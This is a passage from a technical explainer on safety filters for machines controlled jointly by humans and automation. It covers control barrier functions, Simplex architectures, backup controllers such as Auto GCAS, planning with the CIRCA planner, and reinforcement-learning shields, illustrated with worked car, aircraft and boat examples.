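Some command within the actuators' limits must also satisfy the condition. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) requires, in its formal definition of a control barrier function, that the best available u achieve h′ ≥ −αh at every state. The car meets this requirement only inside the set, where h ≥ 0 and full braking makes h′ = 0. Dallas and colleagues require the condition only there, which is enough for a machine that starts inside. If the brakes were weaker than the formula assumes, the car could fail the requirement inside the set too.

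Designers often choose a plausible h without proving this, and the optimisation may then have no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for machines with linear equations that a designer can run in advance to rule this out over a given region. A common alternative is a *slack variable*, an extra term that lets the program violate the condition in exchange for a penalty. The drifting filter has one. Slack ensures that the computer always returns a command, but when the program uses it, the command is no longer proven safe.

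Finally, the machine has to start inside the set. If the filter switches on when the car is 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, then h = −5 and the formula gives −10 m/s², which is more braking than the car can produce. Some filters, including the one by Wabersich and colleagues, are designed to bring a machine back into the set from outside. That only helps if the machine has left the filter's chosen set but is still inside the true recoverable set.

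Earlier designs assumed that either the human or the automation would always be right. A design with a filter assumes instead that the filter will be right. This is an improvement because engineers can measure brakes and test a short program far more thoroughly than they can predict a tired driver. The filter also has a narrower job, since it does not have to find the destination or determine what the driver wants. But the protection depends on the accuracy of the filter's model and measurements, and it is lost if a fault makes the filter wrong at the same time as the human and the automation.

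### Filtering the final command or only the automation's

Everything so far applies to a filter on the final command sent to the actuators. Such a filter can override the human. Overriding the human is not always possible, for instance when a mechanical linkage connects the steering wheel to the road wheels, and some designers don't want it. Several designs therefore filter only the automation's command, which changes what they can guarantee.

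In the design by Uzun and Yildiz, for example, the filter may change only u_a, the automation's part of the sum u_h + u_a that the aircraft receives. It searches for the value closest to the automation's original command, subject to three barrier conditions. Two of them keep the pilot's workload between a lower and an upper bound, where workload is the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. The third keeps the aircraft close to a *baseline*, a simulation that runs alongside the flight and predicts what the same pilot would do without assistance.

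The baseline corrects a weakness in the researchers' earlier filter, which calculated its workload bounds from the aircraft's actual state. When faulty automation pushed the aircraft off course, the bounds moved too, and the filter kept accepting the fault as it grew. A fault in the automation cannot shift the baseline, because the baseline does not depend on the automation.

Turning the automation off (u_a = 0) always satisfies all three conditions, so the program always has a solution.

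Uzun and Yildiz tested it on a simulated F-16 with a simulated pilot that tried to follow a moving pitch-angle target. After ten seconds, they switched on an assistant that copied the pilot model. The assistant either worked properly or had one of four faults. Flying alone, the pilot had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.061 radians, or 3.5 degrees. The table shows the change in error relative to that level.

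| Assistance | Error without filter | Error with filter | Time filter was active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working properly | 30.2% lower | 12.9% lower | 57.7% |
| Steadily drifting command | 13.8% higher | 0.9% higher | 100% |
| Command frozen at one value | 7.5% higher | 0.5% lower | 100% |
| Command with its sign reversed | 61.9% higher | 11.1% higher | 67.1% |
| Command 35 times too strong | 76.7% higher | 13.3% lower | 97.2% |

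The faults made tracking 8 to 77% worse without the filter. With it, tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot-only level in every case. The filter also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked properly, because it kept the aircraft close to how the pilot would have flown it alone.

The proof that "automation off" is always allowed assumes a well-trained pilot. Let e be the difference between the aircraft's actual state and the baseline. With the automation off, e′ = Ae, where the matrix A describes the pilot and the aircraft together. The assumption means that e decays to zero from any starting value.

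A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose e′ = ae when the automation is off, and the filter keeps e between −η and η with the barrier b = η² − e². Then b′ = −2ae². If a = −1, the pilot corrects deviations and b′ = 2e², which is never negative, so the condition holds. If a = 0.5, the pilot makes deviations worse and b′ = −e². At the edge, where b = 0, the condition requires b′ ≥ 0, but b′ is −η². Turning the automation off there violates the filter's condition, so the proof no longer shows that any allowed command satisfies it.

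Even if the filter still found a command, it would keep the aircraft close to a baseline that was itself going out of control. A stable pilot can also be dangerous by aiming for the wrong target. If that target leads into the ground, so does the baseline, and none of the three barriers covers altitude or stalling. When both sources are dangerous, this filter removes the automation's error and leaves the pilot's. In the car example, it would remove the automation's −2 and leave the human's +1.

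*Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026) makes weaker assumptions about the human. A robot arm receives the weighted sum ατ_h + (1 − α)τ_r of the human's torque τ_h and the robot's torque τ_r, where α is the human's weight, not the barrier's rate. The filter can change only τ_r, and it treats τ_h as a disturbance of limited strength that may push in any direction.

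If a car added the driver's command to the automation's and the driver could contribute at most +1 m/s², the automation would have to supply −7 m/s² whenever the total had to be −6 m/s² or lower. This protects even a driver who is always wrong, as long as the limit on the driver's contribution is correct and the automation can outweigh it.

Neither condition is easy to meet on the robot. The designer has to estimate the strongest push from trials, past data or the limits of the human body. A startled person may briefly exceed that estimate, so the design adds extra margins and slack variables. The robot's torque is also scaled by 1 − α, so if the human has 90% of the weight, the robot needs ten times the torque it would need with full control. The design lowers the human's weight when its estimates of the person's attention and performance fall, so protection depends partly on those estimates.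 So far, the only evidence for the design comes from simulations.

### A learned filter for racing drivers

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter designed to avoid both the grid and the hand-made formula. The filter protects drivers in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, without access to the simulator's equations. It acts on the driver's command, so it belongs with the filters on the final command.

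A neural network learns a score Q(x, u), which is the smallest safety margin the car will have if it carries out command u in state x and the best possible commands afterwards. For the car 30 metres from the wall, with one command per second, full braking would score 5 metres, braking at 6 m/s² would score 0.75, and braking at 2 m/s² would score −9.25, which means a crash. The best score available in a state, V(x), measures how safe that state is. The filter picks the command closest to the driver's that does not let this margin shrink too quickly. This is the same barrier condition as before, with learned scores in place of h and h′.

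The network learned these scores by reinforcement learning (trial and error) over many simulated drives. Nobody had to write down how tyres behave, and adding state variables no longer makes the computation unmanageably large.

The researchers compared their new filter with two alternatives in an in-person study of 83 drivers. One group drove with the new filter, one with no filter, and one with a *last-resort* filter, which leaves the driver alone until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then overrides the command. They compared how the groups drove and how the drivers rated their sense of control, comfort and satisfaction.

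The new filter corrected drivers earlier and more gently than the last-resort filter did, much as a smaller α would for the car. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas reports that drivers with the new filter felt more in control and drove more smoothly than those with the last-resort filter.

The new filter kept failures close to zero, clearly fewer than when driving without a filter. It was at least as robust as the last-resort filter, so its main advantages over that filter were comfort and a sense of control.

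The guarantee is weaker here. If the learned scores form a valid barrier function, the theorem applies and the car stays safe whatever the driver does. A few lines of algebra are enough to check this condition for d − v²/16, but the proof in *Safety with Agency* assumes that the neural network meets it. If the network overrated gentle braking by ten metres near one particular corner, the filter would pass a fatal command there, and its calculations would not reveal the error.

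Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation of their filter for computers too slow to run the exact version, but they claim the guarantee only for the exact version.

The racing study measured a success rate in the simulator where the filter had trained, with people who were trying to stay on the track. A driver who steered at the track barriers on purpose might take the car into situations that neither the training nor the 83 drivers covered. A valid barrier function would protect that driver just as well as the others.

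## Backup controllers and safe places to wait

A safety filter needs a margin function that is correct in every state the machine may reach. For a complicated machine, such a function is hard to find and harder to prove correct. A simpler option is to design one manoeuvre that ends in a *fallback state*, a state in which the machine can stay safely, such as standstill for a car. A *backup controller* is kept in reserve to carry out that manoeuvre. The human and the automation can command whatever they like as long as the machine could still complete the manoeuvre.

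### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, for instance because it is a neural network;
- a simple backup controller that engineers have verified;
- a monitor, also verified, that switches to the backup controller before recovery becomes impossible.

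Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*).

For the car approaching the wall, the backup controller could brake at 8 m/s². It can recover from every state in the recoverable set, d ≥ v²/16. A weaker backup controller is still safe but takes over sooner. If it braked at only 4 m/s², it would need 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the monitor would have to switch to it while the car was still at least 50 metres from the wall.

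The monitor also has to look ahead by at least one command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. At each step the monitor predicts where the requested command would take the robot. If the backup controller could not recover from there, the monitor switches to that controller instead of executing the command.

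Two controllers that each keep a machine stable can make it unstable if they alternate too quickly. Jäger and colleagues therefore require the backup controller to stay in charge for a minimum period, called the *dwell time*, before control switches back.

Simplex corrects a dangerous command less precisely than a filter does. Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and receives a new command every half second. The gentlest admissible braking is then about 3.8 m/s². A filter that finds the nearest admissible command would brake at that rate, while Simplex discards the requested command and brakes at 8 m/s². But Simplex doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem while the car is moving.

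### Putting the human and the automation on the unverified side

In most work on Simplex, the unverified controller is a program. But the safety argument doesn't depend on how that controller behaves, so a person, or a person and a program together, can take its place. The driver, the automation and any arbiter or blending rule between them are then all part of the unverified controller. The monitor checks the resulting command in the same way whether one source is wrong or both are.

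Checking the two commands separately, before anything mixes them, is better. The monitor could test the driver's command first and the automation's second, and use the backup controller only if both fail. The driver then keeps control whenever their command is admissible, and the automation can correct the driver when only the driver's command fails. The backup controller supplies a third command, which an ordinary arbiter lacks. This takes at most two checks per step.

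### Black-Box Simplex

Backup controllers can be difficult to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought. One requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and the other assumes nothing about the backup controller's safety.

The second approach sounds reckless, but Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that it can work. In their design, neither controller is verified. A *decision module* checks complete plans and always keeps one good plan in store. Each step runs as follows:

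1. The high-performance controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands to it, making a sequence that should lead to a fallback state.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. It accepts the sequence only if the machine would stay in the safe set throughout, and would also stay there if it repeated the last command forever. An accepted sequence replaces the stored one. After a rejection, the stored one remains.
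4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module deletes that command from the sequence. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and repeats it.

Mehmood and colleagues call a sequence that passes this test *permanently safe*. They prove by induction that the stored sequence is permanently safe at every step. They show that this is true at the start, and that if it is true at one step, it is also true at the next.

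At the start, the designer supplies a permanently safe sequence. For a parked car, it can be the single command "keep the brakes on".

Now suppose that the stored sequence is permanently safe at some later step. The module either rejects the new proposal and keeps the stored sequence, or accepts the proposal, which must also be permanently safe because the module accepts no others. In both cases, the first command takes the machine to a safe state, and the remaining commands are permanently safe from there. The same reasoning therefore applies to every later step.

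This argument does not depend on how good either controller is. Even if both propose dangerous commands at every step, the machine will carry out the last plan that passed.

A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy the safety proof, but the parked car would never move. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the high-performance controller keeps full control if all its commands are admissible, the backup controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

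### The car with a stored plan

Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the driver commands it to hold that speed for the next half second. The backup controller adds full braking after that. The module calculates that the car will be 30 metres from the wall after the driver's command and will then need 25 metres to stop, so it accepts the plan. Half a second later, the car is at 30 metres, and the module still has the rest of the plan stored, which is to brake fully for 2.5 seconds and stop 5 metres from the wall.

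The driver now commands +1 m/s² and the automation −2. The module tests each command with full braking after it.

| Requested command | State after half a second | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver: +1 m/s² | 19.9 m left at 20.5 m/s | 26.3 m | rejected |
| Automation: −2 m/s² | 20.3 m left at 19 m/s | 22.6 m | rejected |

Both fail, so the car carries out the first half second of the stored plan. If the driver and the automation keep repeating their commands, the stop unfolds like this:

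| Time | Distance and speed | Driver's +1 | Automation's −2 | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m, 20 m/s | rejected | rejected | −8 m/s² |
| 0.5 s | 21 m, 16 m/s | rejected | rejected | −8 m/s² |
| 1 s | 14 m, 12 m/s | rejected | accepted | −2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 8.25 m, 11 m/s | rejected | rejected | −8 m/s² |
| 2 s | 3.75 m, 7 m/s | rejected | rejected | −8 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 1.25 m, 3 m/s | rejected | rejected | −8 m/s² |

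After one second of full braking, the car has gained enough room for the automation's gentle braking to be admissible for one step. The passengers would feel the brakes release suddenly and then engage hard again. The car stops about 0.7 metres from the wall. A dwell time of 2.5 seconds would avoid the jolt, and the car would stop 5 metres from the wall.

### What the proof still depends on

The decision module, the model of the machine, the measured state and the first stored plan all have to be correct, and the actuators have to carry out the stored commands. If rain halves the car's braking and the model doesn't account for it, the module will approve plans that hit the wall, as would a filter with the same wrong model.

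A stored plan is a fixed list of commands that does not correct itself, so small errors in the measured speed cause growing errors in position. When Mehmood and colleagues allowed for this in a simulation of seven robots, the module had to check an expanding region of possible positions around each robot. The check took about 2 milliseconds.

If the module runs out of time, it abandons the check and the machine follows the stored plan, so a slow computer reduces performance but not safety. A crash of the whole computer is worse, because the module would stop too. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware. Nesti and colleagues keep everything on one chip but use a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated parts, to separate the neural network from the monitor and the backup controller.

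In Mehmood and colleagues' tests, both controllers were unsafe. They simulated groups of F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew towards its centre. The high-performance controller sent every aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision. The backup controller used neural networks that approximate a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, and it made mistakes with larger groups. With three aircraft and no decision module, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With the module, which required a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely, coming no closer than 1,500.5 feet, in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

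Reachability analysis on a grid would be infeasible here because the 15 aircraft have 240 state variables in total. The module instead checks one plan from one state. On a laptop, the simulation ran only about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. The aircraft took almost a minute to reach the centre, so checking a plan of that length would take about one second for one aircraft and 15 seconds for all of them in turn. New commands were due every two seconds, so on this laptop the aircraft might have followed old plans for much of the flight. Faster code or several processors would help.

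Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object to black-box designs partly because of such delays, which matter more on the small computers inside robots. They return to verified backup controllers, but use several. Their method works out in advance the region from which each controller can recover under different conditions, so the monitor only has to look up which region applies while the robot runs. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, and the design kept a real robot safe while a learned controller drove it. This design seems the better choice for a machine simple enough to analyse in advance. Black-Box Simplex suits machines that have a fast, accurate simulation but no backup controller that anyone can verify.

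In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues had 28 people search for enemy ships from a simulated aircraft flown by an automated pilot. A barrier-function filter was supposed to keep the aircraft out of range of the ships' weapons. When there were many ships, the filter's optimisation sometimes had no solution. With no backup plan stored, the aircraft then flew on into danger without a warning, and took damage unless the human noticed and changed course. With this automation and many ships, only 44.4% of participants correctly answered a question about their surroundings, against 70.3% when they had to avoid the ships themselves. A stored escape route could have protected the aircraft when the optimisation failed, if the route allowed for the ships' movements.

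### A pilot against the limits

In September 2024, a pilot at Edwards Air Force Base in California repeatedly tried to fly the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 fighter jet modified for testing flight software, past limits that its software was enforcing. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the tests, which they believe were the first of a barrier-function controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

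The system continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. The margin h is the smallest distance to any limit during the turn, and it is negative if the aircraft would cross a limit or fail to complete the turn. For the car, with full braking as the backup manoeuvre, the same procedure gives d − v²/16 without anyone having to derive the formula.

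The system then blends the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) while h is positive and λ = 1 when it is not.

The designer chooses β, which sets how close to the limit the backup controller becomes noticeable. This blend, unlike an average of the driver's and the automation's commands, includes a command from a manoeuvre the system has just checked. That command has full weight at the edge of the safe region. Singletary and colleagues prove that the blend keeps the aircraft inside the region whatever the pilot commands, as long as the model is right.

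For the car, with β = 0.2 per metre and a driver who requests +1 m/s², the blend works out as follows:

| Margin h | Weight λ of the backup controller | Command sent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.02 | +0.8 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.37 | −2.3 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0.82 | −6.4 m/s² |
| 0 | 1 | −8 m/s² |

Over five flights, the system completed all 14 planned tests. It kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and on the permitted side of a *geofence*, a virtual boundary. In one test, the pilot banked towards the geofence for about 25 seconds while flying alongside it, and the system cancelled nearly all of his input. When he pulled hard on the stick, the g-force exceeded the 4 g limit by only fractions of a g. The system had held the command to the limit, but the aircraft responded less smoothly than the model predicted.

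When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down. Near the limit, λ rose and the backup controller pushed the aircraft away, then λ fell and the pilot pushed it back. A λ that rose more steeply near the limit would have reduced the motion but left the pilot with less control. Singletary and colleagues chose to keep the pilot's share of control, and λ stayed below 1 throughout the altitude test. Jäger and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks of blending: conflicting commands can cancel out, safety is difficult to prove, and the backup controller may intervene too early. This design has a safety proof, but the flights showed some of the other problems. For example, the system began to act earlier than necessary near the floor.

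The tests covered a limited set of dangers. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes that the angle of attack is zero, so it cannot represent a stall. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and the researchers want to add limits on pitch and angle of attack. Fourteen successes are also too few to show high reliability, since a system that failed one time in ten would still pass all 14 tests about 23% of the time.

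The pilot was also the only source of commands. The proof covers two dangerous sources equally well, but the flights didn't test the combination.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft in regular service carry a backup controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. In Simplex terms, this roll and pull is the backup controller.

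The system addresses a common accident in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some happen because the pilot is disoriented or concentrating on a target, and others because hard manoeuvres make the pilot faint. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation after such a faint at 28 seconds. An aircraft diving at 200 m/s would lose 5,600 metres in that time. A warning cannot move the aircraft, so it is useless to an unconscious pilot, as the "pull up" alarm was on the Germanwings flight.

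In one case, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a high-speed manoeuvre. Auto GCAS began to level the wings and pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder.

The US Air Force has used the system on F-16s since late 2014. By the latest count, it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel will install it on its F-16s. The US Navy also plans to put it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

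Such counts depend on who judges whether the aircraft would have crashed otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes three incidents involving the F-22's version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one. Calculating a success rate also requires the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths on the F-16, but the laboratory helped develop it. Still, a dozen recovered aircraft are stronger evidence than any simulation that a backup controller can work when the pilot is unable to fly safely.

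Auto GCAS is designed to wait until the last moment to intervene. Air Combat Command, which runs much of the US fighter fleet, requires it to activate only when necessary. Altunkaya and Özkol explain that pilots regard early or gentle interventions as a nuisance, because they could have recovered later and more sharply themselves. An ideal recovery uses the strongest command allowed and brings the aircraft exactly as close to the ground as a preset buffer permits. The racing drivers who tried the learned filter instead preferred early, gentle corrections and felt more in control with them. The difference may come from the task. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would constantly interrupt them.

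The system must also "do no harm". It must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to intervene. Altunkaya and Özkol designed an alternative that meets these requirements with barrier functions. Their system avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives.

### How long a fallback state lasts

After Auto GCAS pulls up, the aircraft is flying level or climbing, and the pilot may still be unconscious. This is safe for a while, but the pilot has to wake up before the aircraft reaches higher ground or runs out of fuel. A car parked at the roadside or a drone that has landed can stay there indefinitely, and Mehmood and colleagues suggest these as fallback states. For a fast fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, they suggest circling to give humans time to intervene. Curran and colleagues similarly proposed a holding pattern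 for the 737 MAX.

A holding pattern is permanently safe only in a model that leaves out fuel. If the model includes fuel, circling forever takes the aircraft out of the safe set, so an acceptable plan must end with a landing. An aircraft with 60 minutes of fuel that is 20 minutes from the nearest runway can circle for at most 40 minutes, or less if it must keep a reserve. After that, the decision module must reject every command that delays the landing, even though circling itself is no more dangerous than before.

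Some machines have no state that stays safe without active control. One of the machines Nesti and colleagues tested was a pendulum that a motor balances upright. Cutting the power lets it fall, which is the failure the design has to prevent. The backup controller therefore has to keep balancing it, which it can do only while the sensors, computer and motor all work.

An aircraft whose pilots cannot fly needs a backup controller that can land. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) describes such a landing in Colorado. The pilots of a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had reported a loss of cabin pressure, and Autoland activated itself, took control and landed the aircraft. Landing puts the aircraft in a lasting fallback state, but it is far more complicated than a pull-up. The system has to reach a suitable runway and touch down there, and engineers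 have to verify each extra task.

### When stopping is dangerous

For a car, the obvious fallback state is usually standstill, but where it stops matters. A car that stops on a railway crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway faces a new danger. Stopping can also cause a crash.

Suppose a lorry is following 20 metres behind the car, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The lorry's driver needs one second to react and can then brake at 5 m/s², so the lorry travels 60 metres before it stops. If the car brakes fully, it stops after 25 metres, and the lorry hits it. To avoid this, the car must travel at least 40 metres before stopping, which means braking no harder than 5 m/s².

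If the wall is 45 metres ahead, the car also has to brake at 4.4 m/s² or more to avoid hitting it. Constant braking until the car stops is therefore safe only between 4.4 and 5 m/s². A backup controller that always brakes fully would cause a crash that gentler braking would avoid. A decision module would approve the full-braking plan if its model contained the wall but not the lorry. If the wall is only 30 metres ahead, no constant braking avoids both collisions, and the car needs a clear space to steer into.

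Aircraft have a similar problem during takeoff, when the right fallback changes within a moment from stopping to flying. Once they pass the maximum speed for aborting, the safe plan is to take off and come back to land.

A designer can deal with this by preparing several manoeuvres and choosing among them according to the situation. A car on a motorway could have one plan for steering onto the hard shoulder and another for braking gently in its lane. But the car must know that the hard shoulder is clear to use the first plan, and what is behind it to use the second. Full braking in a straight line needs almost no information about the surroundings, so it is easy to verify, but for the same reason it is sometimes the wrong choice. The better plans depend on detecting other vehicles, which the automation may already be failing to do correctly when the backup controller has to take over.

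## Checking plans against a model of safe states

Black-Box Simplex checks one plan at a time while the machine is running. If a machine has few enough states, a computer can work out beforehand which actions are safe in each one. Curran and colleagues pointed to this approach for the case in which the pilot and MCAS are both dangerous, although they considered it intractable for a whole aircraft. The work they cited began with a robot arm in a simulated factory.

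### A planner that makes failure unreachable

*World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) describes a planner called CIRCA. In the paper's example, a robot arm packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm fails if a part falls off the belt, or if an emergency light comes on and the arm does not press a button within 30 seconds.

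CIRCA describes each state by a list of features, such as whether the gripper is holding a part and whether the light is on. Three things can change the state:

- an event, such as the light coming on, which can happen at any moment;
- a process, such as the 30 seconds running out, which takes at least a known minimum time;
- an action by the arm, which takes at most a known maximum time.

The planner starts from the states the arm could be in at the beginning and works outwards:

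1. It takes a state from its list and finds every event and process that could change it.
2. If a process leads to failure, it chooses an action that is certain to finish before the failure could occur.
3. It adds the states that could come next to the list, leaving out those that the chosen action prevents.
4. If no action is fast enough, it goes back and changes an earlier choice.
5. It stops when the list is empty.

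The result is a loop of tests and actions. For example, the arm tests whether it is holding a rectangular part, which takes up to 0.2 seconds, and if so puts the part in the box, which takes up to 2.5 seconds. CIRCA calculated that the arm must repeat this test at least every 11.2 seconds. In the worst case, the arm grasps a part just after a test has begun, too late for that test to detect it. The next test starts 11.2 seconds later, and the part is in the box after 11.2 + 0.2 + 2.5 = 13.9 seconds. This delay has to be shorter than the time in which a failure could occur.

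Each action the planner chooses rules out some futures, so it doesn't have to examine them. In one version of the task, the features allow more than 5,100 states. CIRCA examined 330 of them and found a plan under which the arm could reach only 158, none of which is a failure.

Planning can take a long time, so one computer makes the next plan while another carries out the current one. The arm therefore needs a safe way to wait for a plan. For example, if a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the arm puts it on a table until a plan for packing it is ready.

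Musliner and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees are "only as good as" the model of the environment. If the model leaves out something that can happen, the plan may lack the action needed to deal with it. The arm's actions must also succeed every time, and its sensors must distinguish any states that call for different actions.

### Leaving out the unlikely states

A CIRCA plan has to cover everything in the model, however improbable, and the computer may not have time for all the tests this requires. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 2013; first presented in 1996) extends CIRCA to estimate how likely each state is. If the tests and actions don't fit into the schedule, the planner drops states below a probability threshold and tries again, raising the threshold until everything fits.

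They applied this to a simulated aircraft. The events they considered too unlikely to plan for included flying into a tornado and the landing gear retracting by itself. The gear could retract at any point in the flight, so including that event would double the number of states.

The original planner guarantees that the machine avoids failure if the model is right. With dropped states, the guarantee holds only if the machine also never enters one of them. Even if each dropped state is very unlikely, the combined chance of entering one may be too high. Suppose the planner drops 200 states, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight, and no flight enters more than one. Then one flight in 50 enters a state that the planner has no plan for.

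The probability estimates can also be too low, because the method saves time by ignoring some of the ways a machine can return to a state. This shortcut never makes an estimate too high, but an underestimate is the more dangerous error when the planner is deciding what to drop.

A planner that ignores improbable states could easily drop the one in which the human and the automation are both wrong. In the earlier invented example, multiplying the two failure rates gave 1 double failure in 100,000 trips, but the figure rose to about 11 when a tenth of the automation's faults also misled the human. A planner with a threshold of 5 in 100,000 would drop this state if it assumed the failures were independent, but keep it if it accounted for the shared faults.

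Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1997), in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States*, accept that a plan with dropped states "cannot claim to be foolproof". They add tests that detect when the aircraft has entered a state the plan does not cover, and the planner then replans from that state. In seven simulated flights, the landing gear retracted just after the aircraft began its final approach.

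| Did the system detect the problem? | Could it command the gear down? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No (2 flights) | not applicable | both crashed |
| Yes (2 flights) | No | one circled until it ran out of fuel and crashed; one landed because the gear extended by itself |
| Yes (3 flights) | Yes | all landed |

Detection clearly helped, but the researchers assumed that the aircraft was high enough and far enough from the runway to wait for a new plan. If a dropped state leads to a crash within seconds, detecting it may not help.

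### Shields

CIRCA chooses all of the machine's actions. If a person could also command the robot arm directly, the planner would have to treat each command as an event that can happen at any moment. No plan can protect against an event that causes failure immediately, since no reaction is fast enough. Something therefore has to check the person's commands before they reach the motors.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call such a check a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They developed it for programs that learn by trial and error and may try any action while learning. A computer works out the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. The model can be coarse as long as it includes everything the real surroundings could do.

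A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions before the program chooses one, or replace an unsafe action afterwards. A shield that replaces actions is a safety filter for a machine with a finite number of states. Like other safety filters, it works whether the human or the automation issues the command.

To find the safe actions, the computer treats the surroundings as an opponent in a game:

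1. It starts with all the states in which no harm is occurring.
2. It removes every state in which, whatever the machine does, the surroundings could force it out of the remaining set.
3. It repeats step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The states that remain form the recoverable set. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results are in this set.

Imagine a boat on a river, with a map that divides the river into squares. At each step, the current carries the boat one row south. The boat can steer west, steer east or go straight on, but it cannot stop. Row 4 is a calm pool where it can stay safely.

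| Row | A (west) | B | C | D | E (east) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | water | water | boat | water | water |
| 2 | water | water | water | rock | water |
| 3 | water | rock | rock | rock | water |
| 4 | pool | pool | pool | pool | pool |

The computer removes C2 in the first round, because a boat there can only move to B3, C3 or D3, which are all rocks. Every other water square has at least one move to a square that remains, so the second round removes nothing. The boat is at C1. Going straight would take it to C2, and steering east would take it onto the rock at D2, so the only permitted move is west.

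Suppose the person goes straight on, because C2 is open water and the rocks beyond it are out of sight. The automation steers east because its sonar has missed the rock at D2. An arbiter could only choose between hitting a rock now and hitting one a step later. The shield blocks both moves and steers west to B2. If the person and the automation repeat their commands there, both moves lead onto rocks, so the shield steers west again, to A3. From there the boat can drift into the pool.

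A simple collision check would have caught the automation's mistake but not the person's, because C2 itself involves no collision and the problem is what follows it.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that produces shields for small grid worlds with little effort, and tests it on a slippery cliff and on a grid where an opponent chases the agent. The tool computes the shield once, before training, for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the agent. It generates its model automatically from the simulated world, so the two should match. For a real river, someone has to make the map, and if the map omits a rock, the shield could steer the boat onto it.

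### When no move is certain to be safe

Suppose the boat turns successfully only nine times in ten, and otherwise goes straight on. To get from C1 to the pool, it needs two successful turns in a row, and the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Any other first move leads to a wreck, so a shield that requires certainty cannot permit any move.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for this case. Its shield normally permits every action that can keep the probability of failure over the next few steps below a limit. If no action meets the limit, it permits the safest one and any others that are nearly as safe. With a limit of 5%, the boat would still steer west because that is the safest action available, even though the probability of a wreck is 19%.

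To keep the computation manageable, the shield also does not count risks the machine has already taken, so the total risk can add up over a long journey. If a shield allowed a 1% risk at every step, a machine that used the full allowance would have a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps.

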